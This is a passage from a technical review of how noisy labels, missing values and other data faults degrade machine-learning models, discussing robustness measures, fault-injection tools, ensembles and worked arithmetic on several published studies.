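Miranda, Oliveira and colleagues (2017), in *How Noisy Data Affects Geometric Semantic Genetic Programming*, adapted both measures to models that predict numbers. They compared two methods that evolve formulas by recombining and mutating candidates and keeping the best-fitting ones. Standard genetic programming (GP) recombines pieces of the formulas, while geometric semantic GP (GSGP) combines formulas so that the offspring's outputs lie between those of the parents. They generated data from 15 known functions, added random errors to up to 20% of the training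 targets in steps of 2%, and repeated each experiment 50 times.

Their counterparts of RLA and ELA are (Ex − E0)/(1 + E0) and Ex/(1 + E0), where Ex is a model's normalised test error at noise level x and E0 is its error on clean data. By the first measure, GP was significantly more robust at every noise level. By the second, GSGP was more robust at 2% and 4% noise, and they found no significant difference at higher levels. GSGP had the lower error on clean data, so its error had more room to increase.

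ELA divides by clean accuracy, which is higher for better models, but the second formula divides by one plus the clean error, which is lower for them. If two models both have an error of 0.5 after noise is added, and their clean errors were 0.1 and 0.4, their scores are 0.45 and 0.36. The model that was worse on clean data therefore gets the better, lower score, the reverse of what happened with C and D. This may explain why the measure shows no significant advantage for GSGP at 6% and 8% noise, although GSGP's raw error was significantly lower at those levels.

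### Fitting a curve to all the noise levels

RLA and ELA each describe one noise level. Mirylenka, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2016), in *On classifier behavior in the presence of mislabeling noise*, describe the whole degradation curve with a formula. They count the correctly labelled training records, S, and the wrongly labelled ones, N, and define the signal-to-noise ratio as

Z = ln((1 + S)/(1 + N)).

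The added ones prevent a division by zero. For 1,000 records, Z is 0 when half the labels are wrong, 2.2 when 10% are wrong, 2.9 at 5% and 6.9 when all are correct. The group then fits an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the accuracy:

f(Z) = m + (M − m) / (1 + b·e^(−c(Z − d))).

Accuracy rises from a minimum, m, to a maximum, M, as the labels get cleaner. The parameter c sets how steeply it rises, while b and d only determine the point Z = d + (ln b)/c, where accuracy is halfway between m and M.

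With the share of wrong labels on the horizontal axis, a sigmoid with its midpoint at 50% and a steepness c of 1 is almost exactly a straight line, so accuracy falls evenly. At 30% wrong labels, accuracy is still 70% of the way from m to M. With c at 3, it is still 93% of the way, and most of the fall comes later, around the midpoint. A model with a steep curve can therefore withstand moderate noise very well.

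The group also defines an "active noise range", which leaves out the top and bottom 5% of the climb from m to M. Its width depends only on c, although they treat it as a separate property. Solving the formula for the two ends gives 2·ln(19)/c, or about 5.9/c.

To test the model, they trained five common classifiers on 24 data sets, 14 of them real, with 0% to 95% of the training labels wrong, in steps of 5%. They kept the test labels clean and averaged the results over ten random splits for each setting. On average, the support vector classifier improved fastest as the labels got cleaner. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar training records, had a smaller gap between its worst and best accuracy, so label quality affected it less.

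The best behaviour depends on the use. In general, Mirylenka and colleagues favour a high maximum and a steep curve. But if the noise level keeps changing and the user wants steady performance, they recommend the classifier whose accuracy changes least over its active range. For two robots that exchange data over a faulty link, they suggest choosing the classifier with the highest minimum.

A low minimum, m, can mean that a model learned its training data well. With two classes and 95% of the labels wrong, a model that learns those labels faithfully will get almost everything wrong. Such extreme noise can arise when a user's preferences change and the old labels no longer apply, which is the case the group has in mind, but careless annotators are unlikely to produce it.

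### When two curves cross

Comparing models at a single noise level can be misleading when one is better at low noise and another at high noise. On four of the 32 data sets in the experiment by Sáez and colleagues, the SVM did better on clean data and C4.5 did better at 10% noise. *Architectural Robustness to Label Noise Using Variational Quantum Circuits* (2026) shows a similar change among medical image classifiers. With 10% of labels flipped at random, the paper's own model, which includes a small trainable quantum circuit, led on four of six image sets. From 30% upwards it led on all six, and at 50% it reached 89.8% on one of them, compared with 58.0% for the best rival. The model's developers ran these comparisons themselves, and they claim no such lead when the wrong labels fall mainly on ambiguous images, which they consider closer to real clinical mistakes. Errors concentrated in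 one group of patients would need a separate test.

An invented example shows what different summaries of a curve capture:

| Wrong labels | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of model P | 96% | 94% | 88% | 74% | 58% |
| Accuracy of model Q | 90% | 88% | 86% | 83% | 78% |

At 10% noise, both models have lost two points of accuracy, and P has the better RLA and ELA. At 40% noise, Q is much better on both measures.

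The area under the curve, divided by the width of the noise range, is the average accuracy over that range. From 0% to 40% noise, the average is 83.3% for P and 85.3% for Q, but from 0% to 20% it is 93% for P and 88% for Q. Because the range can change which model scores higher, it should match the noise the user expects. The average also treats every noise level in the range as equally likely. The area depends on the scale of the noise axis too. Mirylenka and colleagues don't use an area, and on their Z axis it would depend heavily on nearly clean data, because for 1,000 records the step from 0% to 5% wrong labels takes up more of the axis than the step from 5% to 50%.

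The slope shows how much accuracy changes if the noise estimate is slightly off, or how much a laboratory would gain by correcting some labels. Between 30% and 40% noise, P loses 1.6 points of accuracy for each additional percentage point of wrong labels and Q loses 0.5, so correcting labels in that range would help P more. But the slope doesn't show how accurate a model is, since a model that guesses at random also has a flat curve.

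A model's breaking point is the noise level at which its accuracy falls below what the user needs. If the user needs 80% accuracy, linear interpolation gives a breaking point of about 26% noise for P and 36% for Q. If the user needs 90%, the breaking point is about 17% for P, while Q only just reaches 90% without noise. The required accuracy has to come from the task, and changing it can change which model tolerates more noise.

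### Where curves break

Random label noise also has a theoretical limit. If a share η of the labels in a dataset with K classes changes at random, with each of the other K − 1 classes equally likely, then a share 1 − η of the records in each true class keep the right label and each wrong label gets η/(K − 1). The right label remains the most common as long as η is below (K − 1)/K, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. *The Fisher-Rao Loss for Learning under Label Noise* (2022) and *rSDNet* (2026) prove guarantees for particular training methods that hold only below this limit.

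The same arithmetic may explain a result from damaged features. Karr and Ruane (2026), in *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance*, trained four kinds of classifier to tell which of three viruses a short piece of DNA came from. They changed each base in the training sequences with a given probability. The number of correct answers fell linearly, at nearly the same rate for all four, until the probability reached about 0.75. All four then collapsed, assigning almost everything to one virus.

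The collapse at 0.75 may occur because DNA has four bases. If each base changes with probability 0.75 and the three replacements are equally likely, all four bases end up equally probable, whatever the original was. The training sequences are then pure noise, and no classifier can learn from them. This explanation is also consistent with the collapse staying at 0.75 when Karr and Ruane started from sequences they had already damaged. It would mean that the shared breaking point is a property of the fault, not of the classifiers. The results were much less clear when Karr and Ruane changed labels instead of bases.

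Many degradation curves have no sharp break. *From Phase Transition to Systemic Failure* (2026) describes a graph neural network, a model for data about connected items, whose mean squared error rose only from 3.49 to 3.65 as the share of noisy labels increased from 0% to 30%. The spread was about 1, so that rise may be due to chance. Performance then worsened gradually around 50%.

Other accuracy curves don't fall steadily as label noise rises, and a sigmoid can't describe them, because Mirylenka and colleagues assume that cleaner labels always help. *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem* (2026) compares loss functions, the quantities that training tries to minimise, on images with flipped labels. With mean absolute error as the loss, accuracy on the tissue images of PathMNIST fell from 78.5% with clean labels to 48.8% at 10% noise, then partly recovered at higher levels. In theory, this loss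 tolerates random label noise up to the (K − 1)/K limit, which is 89% for PathMNIST's nine classes. But the theory concerns the best classifier that the loss allows, and training doesn't always find it. A sigmoid fitted to these results would smooth over the drop at 10% noise, a level that users might well encounter.

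## Image classifiers trained on faulty data

Relative and equalized loss of accuracy compare a model's overall scores. In a series of studies of neural networks that classify images, researchers at the University of British Columbia (UBC) have instead compared models answer by answer.

### Three faults and three image sets

Niranjhana Narayanan and Karthik Pattabiraman presented the group's tool, TF-DM (TensorFlow Data Mutator), at the DeepTest workshop in 2021. It damages the training data of programs written in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library. The user chooses a type of fault and a percentage, and TF-DM picks that percentage of the records at random. It then gives them wrong labels (mislabelling), adds a second copy of each (repetition) or deletes them (removal). At 30%, a set of 1,000 records has 300 wrong labels, grows to 1,300 records or shrinks to 700.

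Duplicating more of the training data doesn't always do more harm, as Chan, Narayanan and colleagues explain in *Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data* (2021). If TF-DM copies 10% of the records, those records count double, which biases training towards them. When it copies 99%, nearly every record appears twice, so the model trains on almost the same data for longer.

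The size of this bias depends on the share of records copied. When TF-DM copies a share r of the records, those records' share of the training set rises from r to 2r/(1 + r). At r = 10%, it rises to 18.2%, while at r = 99% it rises only to 99.5%. The increase is greatest, about 17 points, when r is 41%. It is almost the same at 30% as at 50%, so it isn't surprising that the harm in the 2021 experiments didn't rise steadily between those amounts.

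The 2021 study used three public image sets: MNIST, with 60,000 handwritten digits for training; CIFAR-10, with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes such as cat and truck; and GTSRB, with 39,209 training photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The researchers trained seven networks on each set, ranging from shallow networks with two main layers to ResNet50, which has about fifty. They mislabelled or removed up to 80% of the training images, or repeated up to 50%, but left the test images clean. They evaluated each setting 20 times.

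### Counting the answers that turn wrong

To compute the accuracy delta (AD), the group takes the test items that the clean-trained model got right and finds the share that the fault-trained model gets wrong. Suppose the test set has 1,000 items:

| | Fault-trained model right | Fault-trained model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained model right | 850 | 50 |
| Clean-trained model wrong | 30 | 70 |

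Out of 1,000 items, the clean-trained model gets 900 right and the fault-trained model gets 880, so accuracy drops by 2 points and the relative loss of accuracy (RLA) is 20/900, or 2.2%. The fault-trained model misses 50 items that the clean-trained model got right, and gets 30 right that the clean-trained model missed. AD counts only the 50 losses, so it is 50/900, or 5.6%.

AD is at least as high as RLA, because AD leaves out the gains, and no higher than the equalized loss of accuracy (ELA), because the lost items are only some of the fault-trained model's errors. ELA here is 120/900, or 13.3%. When a study gives only accuracies, these limits can be used to estimate a range for AD. In a traffic-sign example from Pattabiraman, 30% mislabelling lowered accuracy from 87% to 74%, so AD must have been between 15% and 30%.

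The argument for AD also has a gap. Chan and colleagues introduce it with two models whose accuracies start at 93% and 97% and both fall to 90%, and they conclude that the first has a much lower AD. The first does have a much lower RLA, at 3.2% compared with 7.2%. But with these accuracies, the limits on AD are 3.2% and 10.8% for the first model and 7.2% and 10.3% for the second, so the first could have the higher AD.

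Whether to count gains depends on the purpose. An engineer who has checked a clean-trained model on certain road signs will want to know how many of those signs a retrained model misreads. But if the purpose is to measure the total number of misread signs, a gain matters as much as a loss.

AD is also above zero when no faults are injected. A network starts training from random weights and usually processes the images in random order, so two runs on the same clean data produce slightly different models. Suppose both models classify 900 of the 1,000 items correctly, but each is right on 40 that the other gets wrong. The accuracy drop is zero, but AD is 40/900, or 4.4%. An AD of 5.6% with injected faults would then be only about one percentage point above that baseline.

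Repeating the experiment doesn't remove this floor. Chance differences in accuracy go up as often as down, so they average out over many runs, but AD is never negative, so the part due to chance remains in the average. Researchers therefore need to train the clean model twice, with new random choices, and report the AD between the two clean models as a reference. The 2021 study doesn't include this comparison and lists the clean ensemble's AD as 0, which is the result of comparing any model with itself.

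The coin-flipping classifier scores worse on AD than on RLA. Its AD is about 50%, because half of its correct answers change on the next run. But a classifier that always gives the same answer scores a perfect 0 on both, so AD must still be reported with the clean accuracy.

### Seven networks and their vote

The 2021 study found that networks with high accuracy on clean data were not always resilient. On CIFAR-10, deep networks such as ResNet18 and VGG16 were more accurate than the shallower ConvNet and DeconvNet, but had a higher AD under mislabelling and removal. The group suggests this is because deep networks overfit more. Another possible reason is that weaker networks classify fewer difficult images correctly to begin with, so they have fewer correct answers to lose. However, the deep networks didn't always do worse under repetition, and on GTSRB the recurrent network was both the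 least accurate, at 71.5%, and generally the least resilient.

The group then combined the seven networks into an ensemble, in which each network votes on the label. In one example, a single network trained with 30% wrong labels misclassified a 70 km/h sign as a right-hand curve, but four of the seven still classified it correctly and outvoted the others. With 50% wrong labels, four of the seven were wrong, but each gave a different wrong answer, and a car could treat this disagreement as a reason to alert the driver.

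| Training data | CIFAR-10, ensemble | CIFAR-10, best single network | GTSRB, ensemble | GTSRB, best single network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.28% | 92.77% | 92.40% | 94.74% |
| 30% repeated | 86.93% | 84.57% | 92.02% | 93.21% |
| 30% removed | 82.02% | 79.35% | 88.26% | 86.43% |
| 30% mislabelled | 79.93% | 72.69% | 91.61% | 89.02% |

The ensemble usually outperforms the best single network when the training data is faulty, by as much as 7 points on mislabelled CIFAR-10. The best single network does better on clean data, because the ensemble also counts the votes of weaker networks.

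These accuracies are better evidence for voting than the ensemble's AD, which the group defines differently. The ensemble's AD is the share of test items it gets wrong after faulty training, counting only items that all seven clean-trained networks got right. This restricts the measure to easy items. On GTSRB, the recurrent network was right on only 71.5% of the 12,630 test images, so at most about 9,030 are counted. Removing 30% of the training data lowered the ensemble's accuracy by 4.1 points, a net loss of about 520 images, but its AD was 0.19%, which is at most 17 images. Nearly all of the net loss was therefore on images that at least one clean-trained network had got wrong.

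The selection can change which fault looks worse. Mislabelling lowered the GTSRB ensemble's accuracy by only 0.8 points, less than removal did, but it produced the higher AD, at 0.60%. The selection also affects comparisons with single networks, because a single network's AD covers every item it got right, including difficult ones. The ensemble would probably have had a lower AD than most of its members even if voting had no benefit. Scoring the ensemble and its members on the same items would be fairer.

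The CIFAR-10 figures for mislabelling are harder to explain. Accuracy fell by 10.4 points, but AD was 17.2%, so the ensemble misclassified more than a sixth of the images that all seven clean networks had classified correctly. Unless the ensemble also improved on the others, there can be at most about 6,000 such images among the 10,000 in the test set.

Chan and colleagues also report diminishing returns from enlarging the ensemble from three networks to five and then seven. They compared the sizes by how well disagreement among the networks predicted a mistake. They measured disagreement with the Shannon equitability index, borrowed from ecology, which is 0 when all networks give the same label and rises as their votes become more divided. On CIFAR-10 with 30% mislabelling, the index averaged 0.26 when the majority was right and 0.52 when it wasn't. This gap widened more between three and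 five networks than between five and seven.

Part of that pattern follows from the formula. With ten classes, the index can't exceed 0.48 for three votes, 0.70 for five or 0.85 for seven, so its upper limit also rises by less each time. The group also added the networks in order of resilience, so the last two were the least resilient.

### Which classes and items are lost first

With 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images removed, the ensemble lost the most correct answers on cats, which it mistook mainly for dogs and frogs. It lost few on dogs, although the networks trained on clean data had made many mistakes on them. With 30% of the GTSRB training images mislabelled, two of the four least resilient classes were among the six on which the ensemble trained on clean data had made the most mistakes.

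The evidence doesn't support the group's conclusion that a class's resilience is independent of its accuracy. If four of the 43 classes were drawn at random, two or more would be among those six only about 9% of the time, which hints at a connection. The group also compared the classes only on images that every clean network had classified correctly. For a difficult class, these are its easiest images, so the comparison could hide a real connection.

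A more direct approach is to measure the difficulty of each item. Fabra-Boluda, Ferri and colleagues, in *Robustness Testing of Machine Learning Families using Instance-level IRT-Difficulty*, a work in progress from 2022, used item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty b for each item from a table of right and wrong answers. The chance of a correct answer is

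1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a sets how steeply the chance rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Difficult items are those that only the ablest models get right.

The group trained 18 kinds of classifier on three data sets: printed letters, handwritten digits and a robot's sensor readings. They then added noise to the test features and checked whether the predictions changed. As they expected, predictions usually changed first on the most difficult items, perhaps because these lie close to the boundary between two classes. For some classifiers, difficulty made little difference, and a few changed their predictions more on easy items than on moderately difficult ones. For example, JRip, which learns a list of rules, labelled 479 of the easiest digits "6" before the noise was added and only 256 afterwards.

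Some of these exceptions may come from the measure, Cohen's kappa. It corrects the agreement between two sets of predictions for chance. If a model gives every item in a group the same label before the noise, kappa falls to 0 if even one label changes. Groups of easy items often consist largely of one class, so kappa can make them look more fragile than they are. The JRip result is too large for this to explain fully.

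The experiment tests noise during use and counts changed answers whether or not they were correct, so it can't prove that faulty training data has the same effect. But the GTSRB result under removal suggests that it does, since most of the ensemble's losses were on images that the clean networks already disagreed about. Several clean training runs would allow a direct test, because the share of runs that get an item right indicates its difficulty. The same runs would also provide the missing reference value for AD.

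Losses also depend on where the wrong labels fall. TF-DM originally spread them evenly, but people are more likely to confuse a cat with a dog than with a truck. In *D-semble*, Chan, Gujarati and colleagues (2025) used the error-finding tool Cleanlab to estimate which labels in CIFAR-10 are wrong. It flagged 3,528 labels, or 7.1% of the training set, including 385 cats labelled as dogs and 27 labelled as trucks. The paper assumes that fewer than 5% of the labels are wrong before fault injection, so either Cleanlab flagged too many or the "clean" models had learned from more errors than assumed.

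Chan and colleagues then scaled this pattern up to 30% wrong labels. Of 5,342 cat images, only 1,724 kept the right label, and 1,652 were labeled "dog". If the errors had been spread evenly across classes, about 3,740 cat images would have kept the right label. With slightly more of the same noise, "dog" would be the most common label on cat images. An overall error rate of 30% can therefore be mild for some classes but severe for others.

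### Five remedies compared

In 2022 the UBC group tested ways of protecting networks from faulty training data. Chan, Gujarati and colleagues, in *The Fault in Our Data Stars*, started from more than 200 papers and chose one representative of each of five approaches:

- Label smoothing replaces a label such as (0, 1, 0) with something like (0.033, 0.933, 0.033), so that a wrong label has less influence. The group used a variant called label relaxation.
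- Label correction trains a second network on a verified part of the data to repair labels in the rest.
- Robust loss changes the quantity that training minimises to one that is less sensitive to wrong labels.
- Knowledge distillation trains a network partly on the outputs of an earlier one.
- An ensemble combines the votes of five networks.

They kept CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and replaced MNIST with 5,863 chest X-rays of children, some with pneumonia. Two physicians had checked every label. In one example, 10% mislabelling lowered ResNet50's accuracy on the X-rays from 90% to 55%. This implies an AD of at least 39% without protection.

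| Remedy | Accuracy on X-rays with clean labels | AD with 10% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 91% | 5% |
| Ensemble | 93% | 5% |
| Knowledge distillation | 88% | 13% |
| Robust loss | 74% | 15% |
| Label correction | 78% | 29% |

Across all the experiments, ensembles performed best and label smoothing second best. The other three techniques had mixed results. Knowledge distillation gave ResNet50 the highest clean accuracy on GTSRB, 97%, but its AD reached 42% at 30% mislabelling. Label correction did poorly on GTSRB's 43 classes of traffic signs, but it worked best for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 and the X-rays when half the labels were wrong.

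The group measured each remedy's AD against an unprotected network trained on clean data, so AD includes any harm from the remedy itself. With clean labels, robust loss lowered accuracy on the X-rays from 90% to 74%, a relative drop of 18%. Its AD with wrong labels was 15%, so the wrong labels may have done little or no additional harm. A reference value from a network trained with the remedy on clean labels would help here too.

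The ensemble had an advantage in the comparison because the group built it from the five networks with the lowest AD when unprotected. It also takes much more computing power, since all five networks must be trained and then run on every image. Label smoothing adds very little time to training and none when classifying images, so it is more practical when computing power is limited.

The study also combined faults. Mislabelling together with removal or repetition gave about the same AD as mislabelling alone, which suggests that wrong labels caused most of the degradation.

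### Choosing which networks vote

The 2025 study shows that voting alone is not enough. Chan and colleagues took seven networks, trained all 35 possible ensembles of three on mislabelled CIFAR-10, and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies. At 10% mislabelling, the best ensemble scored 0.16 higher than the worst on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gap grew to as much as 0.47 with more wrong labels.

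Testing with mild faults doesn't reliably identify the best ensemble for severe ones. Across CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, balanced accuracy at 10% faults explained only 39% of its variation at 50%, while the diversity of the networks' predictions at 10% explained 74%. D-semble, the group's search program, therefore searches for ensembles whose members disagree. Given enough time, its best ensembles of three, five and seven networks reached similar balanced accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 30% mislabelling. This is stronger evidence of diminishing returns from adding networks than the 2021 result, because it is based on the predictions themselves.

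The group reports that D-semble's ensembles are, on average, 32% more resilient than the best single network. But the paper describes only training and test sets, with no separate validation set. If the program chose ensembles by their scores on the same test images used in the final comparison, part of the advantage comes from that selection.

*Building resilient ML applications using ensembles against faulty training data*, Chan's 2026 doctoral thesis, still ranks ensembles as the most effective technique and extends the finding to object detection. It also notes that several wrong networks can still outvote the right ones. *ReMlX* (Chan, Gujarati and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method that tries to prevent this by combining networks that rely on different features of an image.

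## Six kinds of data error in tables, in training, in use and in both

The UBC group trained its image classifiers on faulty data but always tested them on clean images. A bank or a telephone company can rarely count on clean records in use, because those records usually come from the same forms and databases as the training records. In *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance* (2022), Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam therefore damaged the training data alone, the test data alone, and both together. They tested 15 algorithms on nine tables.

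A later journal version extended the study to 19 algorithms in the same three scenarios, according to the Hasso Plattner Institute's *Article published in the journal Information Systems* (2025). Meneses, in *Cleaning the Mirror*, counts ten data sets and nearly 5,000 experiments in the journal version. She reports that wrong labels and missing values again did severe harm, while duplicates and inconsistent formats often did little.

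The 2022 experiments covered classification, regression and clustering, with five algorithms and three data sets for each. The classifiers predicted whether borrowers in southern Germany met the terms of their loans, which contraceptive method Indonesian couples used, and whether customers left a telephone company. The regression models predicted house prices, film ratings and the prices of used Volkswagens. The clustering algorithms grouped similar records without labels.

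The group scored regression models by R² and classifiers by F1, averaged over the classes. F1 for one class is twice the number of records correctly assigned to it, divided by the sum of the number assigned to it and the number that belong to it. If 90% of records belong to one of two classes, a model that always predicts that class has an accuracy of 90% but an average F1 of only 0.47. The group scored clustering by adjusted mutual information, which measures how well the clusters match the true classes. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one.

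### Six ways to damage a table

The group wrote a program, which it calls a polluter, for each kind of fault:

- Inconsistent representation: "New York" also appears as "NYC". The polluter replaces some entries in a category column with one or four invented alternatives.
- Missing values: the polluter picks the same share of every feature at random and overwrites those cells with a placeholder, such as −1 for an age.
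- Wrong feature values: it swaps some categories for others and adds random noise to every number in a numeric column.
- Wrong targets: it does the same to the column that the model should predict, so that a "stayed" becomes a "left".
- Duplicates: it adds exact copies of records until the table is up to five times as long, keeping the proportions of the classes.
- Class imbalance: starting from classes of equal size, it makes them more and more unequal until the smallest has only 1% as many records as the largest.

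Altering more entries doesn't always make the data worse. If New York has two spellings in a column, the column is most inconsistent when half of those entries read "NYC", and it is consistent again when all of them do. A yes/no column in which every answer is wrong holds the same information as before. One of the clustering data sets, on forest cover, consists mainly of yes/no columns. When the polluter had inverted all of them, one algorithm, Gaussian mixture clustering, scored almost as well as on clean data.

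For classification and regression, the group used 80% of the records for training and 20% for testing. It damaged the two parts separately, so no record had copies in both. The group raised the severity of most faults in steps of 10% and averaged five runs for each condition. It left most of the algorithms' settings at their defaults, so some models may have performed worse than they could have.

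### Which faults hurt which models

The group summarised the effects in three grades:

| Fault | Classification | Regression | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent representation | low | low | low |
| Missing values | high | high | high |
| Wrong feature values | high | high | high |
| Wrong targets | high | high | low |
| Duplicates | low | moderate | low |
| Class imbalance | moderate | moderate | low |

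The grades have no numerical cutoffs, and they combine scenarios with quite different results. Missing values in training had little effect on classifiers when fewer than 40% were missing. When values were missing only in use, F1 fell faster and ended below that of a model that always predicts the most common class.

With 20% of the training labels wrong, most classifiers lost no more than 10% in F1. All of them did worse than guessing in proportion to the class sizes once 50% of the labels were wrong for two classes, or 67% for three. This is the theoretical limit for random label noise, where the share of correct labels equals one divided by the number of classes. The neural network and the support vector machine (SVM) varied most between the five runs, so their averages are the least reliable.

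Duplicates were mostly harmless, partly because of how the polluter works. As with the image sets, copies distort training only when some records get more of them than others, and in a large table these differences tend to even out. The largest losses were on the loan data, which has only 1,000 records. The neural network got worse there with as few as 5% duplicates. The group concludes that people working with large tables can often skip removing exact duplicates. Near-duplicates, such as the same customer with two spellings of her name, would need a separate test.

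### When the order of the models changes

The regression models rank differently depending on where the faults are. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty that keeps the weights small.

| Fault | Faults in training | Faults only in use |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent representation | linear regression falls sharply, ridge regression much less | ridge regression loses most; trees and the neural network are more stable |
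| Missing values | random forest usually declines slowest | linear and ridge regression lose most |
| Wrong feature values | random forest and ridge regression are most robust, a single decision tree is more sensitive | all models lose more than with faults in training |

The linear models do badly with spellings that first appear in use because they learn a separate weight for each spelling. Software turns a column such as "city" into several columns of zeros and ones, one for each distinct value. If the "NYC" column contained only zeros during training, the model can't learn a sensible weight for it. The model can learn to treat "NYC" much like "New York" when both spellings are in the training data.

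This explains why faults in both training and use can do less harm than faults in use alone. But the group's results for missing values seem to conflict. The group reports that the regression models did best when values were missing in both, but also that on film ratings and car prices they declined faster in this case than when values were missing in training alone. The first statement makes sense as a comparison with missing values in use alone.

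If the records in use will have missing values anyway, the choice is between training on clean records and training on records with similar gaps, and the second was usually better. Deciding whether to repair the records in use requires comparing faults in both training and use with faults in training alone. Cleaning can also create a mismatch between the training data and the data in use. *The effects of mismatched train and test data cleaning pipelines* (2025) reports experiments in which training and test sets were cleaned independently and three regression models were trained on each version of the training data.

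Other researchers study the same problem with Jenga, a program that Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann published in 2021 to test how models handle errors in the data they receive in use. *Out in the Wild* (Papastergios and Gounaris, 2025) used Jenga to damage 67 data sets for TabPFN, the neural network that came close to the best possible classifier in simulations. TabPFN isn't retrained for each table but reads the training records as context and predicts the rest. Papastergios and Gounaris injected missing values, swapped categories and multiplied numbers by 10, 100 or 1,000, in 10%, 20% or 40% of the records, and repeated each experiment ten times.

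They measured how far the errors shifted TabPFN's internal representation of each record, and found that even undamaged records shifted when others contained errors. Clean context usually made the shift smaller. This differs from the Potsdam result for missing values, where training on faulty data helped, but a smaller shift doesn't necessarily mean better predictions. They didn't test faulty context with clean records in use, a combination they consider impractical. The Potsdam group needed the equivalent, faulty training data with clean data in use, to see how much of the harm comes from learning the wrong rule.

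### What stands in for a missing value

Many algorithms can't process an empty cell, so the Potsdam group filled each one with a placeholder outside the feature's normal range. The group chose the placeholders by hand and notes that −1 and −1000 might give different results. The difference can be very large for linear regression.

Suppose a linear model gives age the weight w. If the placeholder c replaces a true age x, the prediction changes by w(c − x). Suppose also that the model fits its clean training data by least squares, and that a share q of the ages is then missing at random in use. On average, the mean squared error rises by

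q × w² × [(c − μ)² + σ²],

where μ is the average age and σ its standard deviation. With an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 12, the term in square brackets is 1,825 for a placeholder of −1 and about 1.08 million for −1000. Filling the gaps with the average age would reduce it to 144. The same missing values therefore do almost 600 times as much damage with −1000 as with −1.

A decision tree that splits on whether someone is under 30 sends −1 and −1000 down the same branch and makes the same prediction for both. That prediction can still be wrong, but the size of the placeholder doesn't affect it. The finding that missing values in use hurt linear models most therefore depends on the placeholders. Filling in averages instead might have made the gap between linear models and trees much smaller.

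Training on data with placeholders also helps the two kinds of model differently. A tree can learn to treat records with an age below zero as a separate group, while a linear model has to use the same weight for real ages and placeholders.

A missing value can be informative. In the film data, the number of episodes was missing only for films, so a model could use a distinctive placeholder to identify them. The group therefore didn't count these gaps as faults. Its polluter for missing values removes them completely at random, so the gaps it creates carry no such information. None of its polluters concentrate errors in one group of people, a pattern that can make a model unfair as well as inaccurate.

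### Measuring stability across faults

There are two ways to measure stability across faults. The first is the standard deviation of a single model's losses across the faults. Of the two invented classifiers in the introduction to fault injection, one lost 6, 5 and 7 points, a standard deviation of 1.0, and the other lost 1, 2 and 15 points, a standard deviation of 7.8.

The second describes a set of models and shows whether the same ones do well under different faults. Researchers rank the models from smallest to largest loss under each of two faults, and calculate Spearman's rank correlation,

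ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and values near 0 mean that one order says little about the other.

The Potsdam group doesn't calculate this, but its descriptions of the regression results allow a rough estimate. The order below for missing values excludes the case where values are missing only in use, and the order for wrong targets comes from the car data.

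| Model | Rank under missing values | Rank under wrong targets | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Ridge regression | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Linear regression | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Neural network | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Decision tree | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 18, so ρ is 1 − 108/120, or 0.1. This figure is very coarse because there are only five models. Swapping the random forest and the neural network in one of the two orders would make them match perfectly. Even so, someone who tested only with missing values would have chosen the random forest, whose performance fell sharply when the car prices in the training data were wrong. Averaging the ranks would put ridge regression first, although it leads under neither fault.

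The group suggests why wrong prices harmed the linear models less than the forest. The polluter's noise is as likely to raise a price as to lower it, so with over 15,000 cars the errors largely cancel out when the model fits a straight line. A decision tree can divide the data so finely that it fits individual errors. If the wrong prices had all been too high, fitting a straight line would have given much less protection.

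### Equal percentages are not equal doses

How much a model's results vary from one fault to another depends on how much of each fault the researchers inject. Injecting 20% missing values does a very different amount of damage from injecting 20% wrong labels, so using the same percentage for both doesn't make the comparison fair.

The same error percentage can damage different amounts of data, depending on the type of error and the number of features in the table. The loan data has 20 features and 800 training records, so removing 20% of the feature values damages 3,200 cells, while flipping 20% of the labels damages 160. Removing the values would leave only about 1% of the records with all their features (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012), whereas flipping the labels would leave 80% with the right label. In the car data, which has eight features, about 17% of the records would remain complete after 20% of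 the feature values were removed.

Each wrong label can do much more harm than a missing value, even though the missing values affect more cells. A model can often make up for a missing feature by using related ones, and the placeholder marks the gap, but there is no such marker for a wrong label.

This difference remains when both faults affect the same column. Suppose a column contains "yes" and "no" equally often, so each entry carries one bit of information. If 20% of the entries are missing, an average of 0.8 bits per entry remains. If 20% are flipped, only

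1 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.28

bits remain, because any entry might be wrong. Flipping just 3% of the entries loses about as much information as removing 20%. At 50%, flipping has destroyed everything, while half the information survives if the entries are merely missing.

For numeric features, the dose depends on how the feature is expressed. The Potsdam polluter scales its noise by the feature's average. At the 10% level, the noise has a variance of 0.1, and so a standard deviation of 0.32 times the average. For a car's year of manufacture, with an average around 2,000, this is more than 600 years, which would destroy almost all the information in the feature. The car's age contains the same information, but would receive noise of only a year or two if the cars were about five years old on average. This may be one reason why wrong feature values did the most harm on the car data.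 Scaling the noise by each feature's standard deviation would avoid the problem.

The choice of dose can reverse a comparison of stability. Suppose that at 20% of each fault, model G loses 8 points to missing values and 8 to wrong labels, while model H loses 4 and 8. G looks perfectly stable because its two losses are equal. If the researchers remove 40% of the values instead, and this doubles both models' losses from missing values, G loses 16 and 8 points and H loses 8 and 8, so H now looks perfectly stable. The rank correlation is less sensitive to the dose, because the order of the models under a fault changes only where their degradation curves cross.

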